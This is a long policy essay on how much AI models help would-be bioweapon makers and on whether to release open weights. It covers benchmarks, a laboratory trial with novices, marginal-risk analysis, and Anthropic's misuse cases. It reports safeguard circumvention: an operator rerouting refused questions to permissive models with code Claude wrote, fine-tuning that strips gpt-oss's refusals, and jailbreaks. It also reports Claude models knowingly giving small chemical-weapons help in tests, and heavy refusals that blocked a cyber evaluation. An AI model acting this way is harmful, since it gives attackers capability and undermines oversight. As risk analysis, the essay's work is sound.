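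Collins later distinguished kinds of tacit knowledge, which helps explain how far AI might change this. Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has bothered to write it down or knows that the other person needs to hear it. A model can patiently answer questions in the middle of an experiment, so it could supply much of this knowledge. Other tacit knowledge is physical skill that comes from practice. A model can't practise for its user, though a robot might make some of the practice unnecessary.

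Anterola and colleagues conclude that physical and practical barriers still limit attackers but are eroding, so reassurance based on them should be checked regularly. In support, they cite recent work including AI agents linked to smart glasses and robots that assist people during laboratory work, and a 2025 paper by Brent and McKelvey that challenges the assumption that tacit knowledge will stop a novice. None of this work shows anyone making a weapon from start to finish with AI's help. Their conclusion seems right, and it means that a threshold written this year should include a review date.

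They also tried to turn the developers' language into a number, but failed to do so for biology. Analysts can count real hacking attacks and watch models attempt complete ones on practice networks, but they have almost no biological attacks to count. No single biology test covers every stage, has been accepted outside one company and is still hard enough to tell strong models apart. Experts can estimate how likely a hypothetical novice is to succeed at a hypothetical stage, but nobody can check those estimates against real events.

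### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this thin, the outcome often depends on who has to provide it. American courts put that burden on the government when it tries to block publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not justified stopping them. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Warren knew of that ruling and still stopped *The Progressive* from publishing, because he thought the possible harm was much greater.

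Under their own policies, AI companies have often taken precautions without proof that a model is dangerous. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached its "High" capability level but treated the model as if it had. In August 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to hacking, announcing that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in an upcoming model.

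This precaution is a fairly small burden for the developer of a closed model, who can add filters and monitoring and still sell the product, although the model will wrongly refuse some researchers. The developer of an open model who applied the same standard would have to withhold the weights and give up the release entirely. So a "cannot rule it out" rule favours companies that sell access to closed models, even though it looks neutral. It also favours large developers over small ones, because ruling anything out takes expensive tests and scarce experts. The rule most clearly protects the people who would die in an attack, and they have no part in negotiating it.

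A rule that requires proof of harm favours open developers and the people who use their models. It also favours any attackers among those users, because for biological weapons the clearest proof would be an attack. Other proof may never become public, because the experiments that could provide it are restricted.

Precaution also has a problem with evidence. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at Mila, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as Zhang relates. If he is right, no capable model could meet a demand for proof of safety. Decisions would then depend on how cautious the testers felt, and "cannot rule it out" could gradually become a ban on open models without a vote.

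One way out is to ask how likely the danger has to be before withholding is worth its cost. Call that likelihood *p*, the loss from publishing a dangerous model *H*, and the loss from withholding a safe one *C*. Withholding is the better choice when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

As a hypothetical example, if publishing a dangerous model would cost $100 billion and withholding a safe one would cost $1 billion, the developer should withhold a model whenever its chance of being dangerous exceeds about 1%. Requiring proof of danger would be reckless, because the developer would then publish even a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous. But withholding a model over a one-in-a-million chance would be foolish too, since it would give up $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $100,000. If withholding a safe model cost $20 billion instead, the threshold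 would rise to about 17%.

Anterola and colleagues propose a line for biology that falls between waiting for proof that a model gives serious help and having to rule out every possibility that it does, although they don't present it as a burden of proof. Experts would estimate how much a model raises a novice's chances at each stage and how unsure they are, and a computer would run the whole chain many times with different values. A model would cross the line if it multiplied the chance of success by more than an agreed figure, for example two, in at least a tenth of the runs. It would also have to help at the practical stages that now stop most people, because models have already made planning about as easy as they can. A developer would then have to act on a 10% chance of serious help. The method depends on expert estimates that do not yet exist.

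## How much AI models help someone make a biological weapon

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the other tools available. They measure it on harmless substitutes: exam questions, computer exercises, written plans and laboratory work. Models have mostly appeared more helpful on the substitutes that least resemble an attack. But few studies come close to the real task, and the largest of these tested models that are now more than a year old.

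### Exam questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and several partners published in April 2025, has 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. A typical question describes what a researcher did and what happened, then asks for the most likely problem. The test's makers wanted questions that a search engine could not answer. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that by May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

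The experts' score looks worse than it is, partly because of the test's format. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes questions that list four to ten statements and require the person answering to pick out all the true ones. Someone with a 75% chance of judging each statement correctly would get a five-statement question entirely right only 24% of the time. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues.

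The models took the test in the same format, so their lead is real. But they lead at diagnosing problems that an expert has already described well, and a novice may not notice the detail that matters. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore treats it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Beam's developer used only the 107 questions without images, out of 279 in its version, so Beam's score cannot be compared directly with results on the full test.

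Models do less well when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked them for the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An attacker working alone would face many such decisions with nobody to give hints. The test is small, each agent attempted each task once, and the criteria reward agreement with what the laboratory did, which may not always have been the best choice.

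OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* suggests one reason older tests may overstate models' abilities. Many use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, whereas everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting results.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave people with little or no experience of complex biology eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy did the written work, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks with either AI models or only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

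Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices using models beat experts who had only the internet. Both groups could look things up, so this result counts against the argument that a model merely repeats what anyone can find. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, who co-wrote the study, says there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between asking a question and searching for the pieces of an answer.

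The scores are less impressive than the multiple. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so the assisted novices were still wrong about five times in six. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, well below the 43.8% that o3, a model they were allowed to use, had scored by itself. Many evidently could not tell which of the models' answers to trust.

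The study is good evidence that models help beginners with difficult biology tasks on a computer. It is weaker evidence of how much they help, because the written results come from ten people, participants knew which condition they were in, and some had previously worked on testing language models. Participants also didn't have to carry out any of their answers as experiments.

Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Closed models with weak safeguards can evidently provide uplift too, so the figures do not measure how much more uplift publishing the weights would add.

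### Written plans

Early planning studies found little evidence that AI models helped. In January 2024, Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND published an exercise in which small teams role-played planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The models dated from 2023 and often refused to help, which would have limited any advantage they gave.

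OpenAI ran a similar study that month with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. It gave some of them a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies show that the models of 2023 gave no large advantage in planning, but they provide almost no evidence about models three years newer.

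Developers' later tests have found that models help more. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, novices wrote better plans with its models, which contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues point out, however, that such trials had only about eight to ten participants. Anthropic's 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with PhD-level biologists. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Neither group produced a fully workable plan.

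That result is more relevant to current models than the 2024 studies are, because the trial used a newer model and expert participants. But Anthropic designed, ran and reported the trial itself, and a better score on paper does not measure how much more likely an attack would be to succeed.

Developers have also had to make decisions based on such results, including how to rate Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-Rosalind-6. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Anthropic's later Fable model passes most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8, which the company considers safer in those fields. These decisions are judgments about how much caution is sensible, and in none of them did developers report that a person had made anything dangerous with a model's help.

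### Is the skill really in the hands?

Olvera gives the usual reason for discounting exams and plans as evidence in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. Models help a great deal with preliminary research, she writes, but most of the later steps are physical and need equipment, manual skill and judgment that takes years to develop. In her example, an attack with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, has less than a 1% chance of succeeding overall.

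In a 2025 paper for RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey challenged the part of this argument that rests on tacit knowledge. They argued that people can put much of what experts call tacit knowledge into words, and that motivated people without formal training have mastered demanding technical work before. They questioned three models from 2024 about a difficult virology task and judged the guidance accurate. In their view, developers who called their models low-risk because of tacit knowledge had assumed it was a barrier when they needed to test whether it was.

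Their criticism of the developers is fair, since a barrier that nobody has measured is a poor basis for a safety claim. But their own evidence has a similar gap. Two well-informed authors judged the models' answers, but no beginner tried to follow those answers, which would require a laboratory.

### Novices in the laboratory

In an early pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), about ten people with no laboratory experience tried a common, harmless procedure. Some used an AI model and the internet, and the others used only the internet. The group with the model did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a study this small was unlikely to produce a significant result.

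Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran the much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that modelled parts of making a virus. They used harmless materials and had no teacher or written instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

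Participants with models could use the best systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which at first included o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. The developers had switched off the separate filters that block dangerous biology requests, so they cannot explain the result, and in that respect the trial resembled using an open model.

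The main question was how many people would complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Almost nobody did, and the models made no visible difference.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
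| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

This result suggests that the models of 2025 could not turn beginners into competent virologists within two months. The people with models did slightly worse than those without, and both groups did much worse than the forecasters had expected.

The trial does not show that the models were useless. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with models cutting a beginner's chance of success by three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

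Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio of 1, meaning no effect, is well within that interval, so the trial does not rule out that AI made no difference. Ratios of 1.5 and 2 are also within it, and either would be a real benefit. The result is fairly strong evidence only against very large effects, such as a fivefold improvement. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

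Other results suggest some benefit. Of the people with models, 68.8% grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the group with models did so about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 stages across four tasks, and a larger share of the group with models reached 21 of them. Such partial progress could matter a great deal to an attacker who had more than eight weeks to work.

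How much a 1.4-fold improvement matters depends on how many steps it applies to. In Olvera's seven-step example, raising the chance of success at every step from 50% to 70% would raise the chance of completing all seven from 0.8% to about 8%. If the help reached only two steps, the chance would rise to just 1.5%. The trial showed no sign of such compounding. The same statistical model estimated a 1.32-fold improvement for the core sequence, no higher than for a typical single task, though that estimate is just as uncertain.

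### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The obvious explanation for the low success rates is that beginners lacked bench skills, and some of the evidence supports this. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

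But the models were part of the problem. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) suggests that, in one task, bench skill was less of an obstacle than it first appeared. Before the bench work, participants had to make some choices that they could settle entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. But when reviewers read the laboratory notebooks, they found that only 29 had actually tried a combination and method that could have worked, which puts the success rate at 41%.

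So bad advice probably caused much of the failure, and better models can correct it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This partly supports Brent and McKelvey's argument. But 17 of the 29 people who had a workable approach still failed. Nobody knows how many of the others would have succeeded with better advice, and the reviewers did not test the newer models with a new group of beginners in the laboratory.

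As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published such a trial. There also seems to be no laboratory trial of people who already have some training, although they may be the more important group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology could benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Professional scientists use AI heavily but seem to get less help from it in the laboratory than at their desks, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

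### What experts expect

Researchers have also asked experts to estimate risks that experiments can't measure. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, those chances would add up to about 3% and 14%.

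The experts thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. Their median estimate fell back to 0.4% if developers kept such models closed and protected them against jailbreaking, and governments required checks on DNA orders. This gives some support to withholding weights, but the estimate combines the model safeguards with the DNA checks, so it does not show how much either would achieve alone.

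GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert estimates to turn test results into a risk. It imagines that AI makes an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and there would be about 12,000 more deaths a year on average. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic:

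12,000 ÷ (0.010 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million

Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for open models was about eight times higher. Both figures are estimates rather than measurements. The laboratory trial found no sign of a ten-point rise in success, but it could not rule one out, because its confidence interval extended to an increase from 6.6% to about 17%. The trial's tasks were also much easier than making a real pathogen, so even a ten-point rise on them would not have confirmed GovAI's scenario.

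These forecasts are opinions, and similar ones have both overestimated and underestimated models. Forecasters expected models to more than double beginners' success rate in the laboratory trial, which did not happen. Most experts in the 2025 survey did not expect a model to match top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but o3 seems to have done so within months. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists have not reached a consensus on the level of risk.

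### What a decisive study would need

A decisive trial would have to be bigger. Suppose a model doubled the share of beginners who complete the core tasks, from 6.6% to 13.2%. By the usual sample-size formula, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. According to a co-author's account published by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 640 people would cost about $8 million.

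It would also need to include people with some biological training as well as beginners, give participants practice in questioning models, and last longer than eight weeks. Participants would have to connect the steps themselves and obtain their own supplies, whereas Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials and let people work on separate tasks. To inform decisions about open weights, a third group should use the best open model already available, so that the trial can measure what the next release would add. The results would have to be published quickly. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had replaced most of the models in the trial.

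Money could solve most of these problems, but not the ethical one. Steph Guerra of RAND told The Irish Times that biosafety risks often make it impossible or inadvisable to run a study showing that AI can help someone build an influenza virus. Researchers can use harmless substitutes, as Active Site did, but these leave out some of the difficulties of a real weapon, including spreading it. Participants in a more realistic trial would also learn more dangerous skills, so organisers would have to vet them, and vetted volunteers differ from attackers in motive and perhaps in persistence.

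Secrecy limits what the public learns from the studies that do take place. Active Site had an advisory board of virology and security experts approve publication. The results most relevant to policy are also the ones researchers would be least willing to publish in full. Developers also withhold parts of their own findings. SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and called its review the first external one of its kind, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *OUR PICKS*.

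More such reviews would help, because outsiders could check a developer's reasoning without publishing the dangerous details. In RAND's *Canary*, a joint project with METR, researchers plan to evaluate models before release. Britain has announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab could afford a trial several times the size of Active Site's, but up to two-thirds of its money would come from companies whose models it might have to judge.

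## What an open release adds to the risk already there

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already pose. A model that greatly helps an attacker adds little risk if he could already download another that helped him nearly as much. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for assessing marginal risk. Most of its 25 authors were academics, but some were employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in open models.

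### Six steps

The method comes from computer security and has six steps. The right-hand column below shows them applied to an imaginary open-weight language model that is slightly better at biology than any open model now available.

| Step | What the analyst should state | A new open-weight model and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how | Someone with a biology degree and some laboratory experience, working alone, who wants to make a known pathogen |
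| Existing risk | How great the danger is without the new model | Low but not zero. Experts surveyed in 2025 put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and this person can already use textbooks and older open models |
| Existing defences | What already stands in the way | The difficulty of laboratory work, controls on dangerous materials, checks on DNA orders, and public health services |
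| Evidence of added risk | What the person could do with the new model but not without it | Thin. Test scores show mainly what a model knows, and the largest laboratory trial, with models from 2025, found no clear benefit to beginners |
| Ease of defence | Whether society could adapt to the added risk | Slowly. The developer cannot withdraw the weights, though governments could tighten checks on DNA orders |
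| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the answer depends on | That test scores track real ability, that the person would choose this model, and that nobody makes it much more dangerous after release |

The fourth step matters most, and the answer depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that this person's chance of success is 1 in 10,000 with a library, 2 in 10,000 with the best existing open model and 2.2 in 10,000 with the new one. The new model more than doubles the chance compared with the library and raises it by a tenth compared with the existing model. Both comparisons are correct, but people on opposite sides of the dispute often quote only one. Kapoor and colleagues allow for a third baseline, the same model offered only through its developer's servers, but warn against assuming that such a release is safe, since its safeguards can fail too.

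Kapoor and colleagues used the six steps to grade seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. In biology, they graded a 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues on whether untrained people could obtain and make pandemic pathogens. It described the threat clearly and covered some existing defences, but it did not adequately address the other four steps. For example, it did not compare the model's help with what people could find online. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Their method does not always favour release, and their own analysis found that open image models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images of real people.

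The method has acknowledged limits. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. In biology, the fourth step is also often hard to complete, because critics can seldom prove that a release would add much risk, nor can developers usually show that it would add little unless they have tested what malicious users could do with the model.

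### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the finished model refused dangerous requests, which is little help in judging what it can do after someone has altered it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how five OpenAI researchers instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who knew how to train models and could spend more than a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

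The safeguards were easy to remove, and the model was about as capable without them. The researchers then trained it further on biology and let it search the web. They compared the result with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse, to represent what someone might get by jailbreaking a closed model. They also compared it with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.

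| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1 |
| Long written answers on the stages of an attack | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting 52 procedures that experts had used but not put online | Worse | Better than all three, by a statistically significant margin |
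| Average of four tests run with SecureBio | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than R1 with web search |

The altered model outscored the human experts on the written answers. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even after the researchers gave it extra training for that task.

OpenAI had two reasons for releasing gpt-oss. The altered version was no better overall than o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold, so its absolute level of ability seemed tolerable. It was also only slightly ahead of models anyone could already download, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

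The comparison with other open models probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give those models the same harmful training. When they tested gpt-oss without that training or web search, at least one other open model scored at or near its level on most of the tests. But the researchers may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was small and incomplete and their software tools were simple, so a better-equipped team might have made the model more capable. A lone beginner could not repeat OpenAI's training, but could download the resulting model if someone else did the training and posted the weights.

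The study supports the claim that releasing gpt-oss added little to the risk in August 2025, but its comparison with o3 does not show that the existing risk was small. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 had outscored the experts. OpenAI judged that o3 was still below High, but in July 2025 it had started treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

### How far open models are behind

Open models have improved a great deal since then. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of general ability. On this index gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot published in April 2026, scores 151.6. The error ranges for o3 and Kimi K2.6 overlap, but an open model had probably passed o3 about a year after o3's release. A developer with a model as strong as Kimi K2.6 could no longer rely on the first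 half of OpenAI's reasoning.

The index is less informative about biology. A Qwen 3 model that Alibaba published 11 days before gpt-oss scores 145.8 on it, five points more than gpt-oss. Yet OpenAI's researchers found that gpt-oss did better at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, even before they altered it. A model's general ability is therefore only a rough guide to how much it adds to biological risk.

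In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had earlier estimated three months. Neither estimate takes account of Kimi K3, which came out in July. GLM-5.2 is the Chinese model that Hugging Face's staff used to investigate the attack on their servers. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a Claude model four months older.

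Four to seven months is thus a fair summary. However, public tests may make open models look closer than they are, because developers can tune models to do well on them.

Evidence on biology is scarcer. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* summarises the results. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and it refused none of the tasks. Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish testing it on hacking. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in CAISI's comparison.

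Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." An attacker needs a model that will answer him, and the best one may be an open model some months behind the leaders. Comparing models only by ability therefore underestimates what a good open model adds. Models should be compared by what an attacker could get from each one, with any safeguards he cannot remove still in place.

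Few developers publish enough testing to make that comparison. Paskov and colleagues found large gaps in developers' testing of open models, which they attribute partly to methods that developers designed largely for closed models. A test of how a model behaves behind its developer's filters is much less useful when strangers will run the model without them.

### What closure buys

The developer of a closed model can respond to misuse by banning accounts, as Anthropic did over work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five such cases in unusual detail, but leaves out the names, institutions and countries of the people involved. They were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm or that an attack was imminent.

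In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research at a military institute. The research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity. Such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. When Anthropic investigated, it found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the network that disguised their location, and warned other AI companies and governments.

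The operator returned within days and changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code, because the operator had presented the change as a fix for excessive refusals. *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) reported Anthropic's claim that it had disrupted every operation the company described. "Disrupted" is fair, but this operation continued afterward.

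Another case shows a more lasting benefit. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked the most dangerous parts of the work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that these gave mainly clerical help, much less than a stronger model would have. If Anthropic had published the weights of its best model, the researcher could have used it without the filters.

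In the other three cases, the filters let most or all of the work through. In one, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The other two involved toxins and venoms with medical uses. Anthropic had designed its filters mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, and it concedes that a filter cannot reliably detect a technical user's purpose. It concludes that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to vetted users. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so this conclusion suits its business, but the cases support it reasonably well.

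Closed models also fail in ways unrelated to a user's location. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests where they operated a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). People jailbreak closed models, as someone reportedly did with Fable, and criminals steal credentials for them. In one hacking case that Anthropic describes, an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for all kinds of reasons in the first half of 2026, which suggests active enforcement but also that new accounts are easy to open.

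Developers can copy abilities from a closed model without obtaining its weights. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI labs of covertly collecting Claude's answers and using them to train their own models. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even when few of the answers concern biology, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic competes with these labs, so outsiders have reason to check the claim. If the claim is right, every powerful closed model helps make the next open one more capable.

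These failures reduce the value of closure without eliminating it. Let *a* be an attacker's chance of success with the best unrestricted model already available, *b* the chance with the new model if nothing restrains it, and *s* the share of attackers who get past a closed model's safeguards. Attackers who fail to get past them fall back on the older model. Then:

- an open release adds *b* − *a* to the average attacker's chance
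- a closed release adds *s* × (*b* − *a*)
- closure therefore saves (1 − *s*) × (*b* − *a*)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that *a* is 2 in 10,000, *b* is 3 in 10,000 and 40% of attackers get past a closed model's safeguards. An open release adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk and a closed one adds 0.4 in 10,000, so keeping the model closed prevents 60% of the added risk. It would prevent none if every attacker could jailbreak the model, or if an equally good open model already existed. The platform operator who sent refused questions elsewhere was relying on *a*. The benefit of keeping a model closed lasts only until an open model catches up, which currently takes roughly four to seven months.

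The formula leaves out detection. Anthropic learned about a network of researchers and told governments about it, though some of the researchers later regained access. But a closed developer can see only the part of a project that uses its models. One consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on locally hosted models, so it was unaffected when Anthropic banned the account.

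### Small steps that add up

OpenAI's researchers pointed out a danger in their own method. If each developer compares its model only with the open models already available, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them making a large difference. Suppose each release raises the risk by 10% over the last. After ten releases the risk has multiplied by

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

although every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added only a tenth. Critics call this a ratchet, because a developer cannot take back released weights and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

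Imprecise tests make the problem worse. Wallace and colleagues reported error ranges several points wide on some of their tests, and the laboratory trial of beginners could easily have missed a doubling. A developer whose model raised the risk by 10% would probably find no measurable increase, and ten developers in a row could honestly report the same result.

The baseline for judging added risk rises as developers release stronger open models. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models of mid-2025. If it ran the same comparison in 2026, it would use models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and it could conclude that a model much stronger than gpt-oss adds little risk.

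Defenders of the marginal method can reasonably reply that once nine of the ten models are public, withholding the tenth only stops the risk from rising from about 2.4 to 2.6 times its original level, while the public loses all the benefits of that model. The developer of the tenth model is not responsible for the other nine. Defences may also improve between releases. If they cut the risk by 10% after each release, they would slightly more than offset the 10% increase the release caused (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99), and after ten releases the risk would be about 10% lower than at the start.

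This reply works for a developer deciding about one model, but less well for a government, whose rule would apply to all ten. Without a rule, the risk rises to 2.6 times its original level, and an effective rule might prevent any of that increase. Defences may also not improve on schedule, so a government that relies on them would have to measure their progress as carefully as it measures the models.

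The alternative is a fixed baseline, which compares every new model with the tools available on a set date. OpenAI's High threshold uses the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. If a rule capped risk at twice its starting level, the seventh release in the example would pass, at 1.95 times that level, and the eighth would fail, at 2.14 times.

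A fixed baseline has weaknesses too. If a developer not bound by the rule publishes the eighth model, the rule still stops everyone else from publishing an equally capable one, even though doing so would now add almost nothing to the risk. The comparison also becomes less informative over time, as more models fail it.

Governments could use the marginal figure to help decide whether stopping a particular release would do more good than harm, and the total since the fixed date to decide when to strengthen defences or try to bring more developers under the rule. They would also need a policy on when to move the date forward. Better defences would be a good reason, for example once every DNA maker checked its orders and outbreaks were detected much faster. The publication of a more dangerous model would not be, because moving the date for that reason would start the ratchet again.

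## Whether dangerous knowledge can be left out of an open model

A developer could avoid the ratchet by publishing a model that was good at everything except weapons. Nobody could unlock an ability the model had never gained, so much of the dispute over open weights would disappear. Whether anyone can build such a model depends largely on when in training the developer acts.

### Refusals and what lies beneath them

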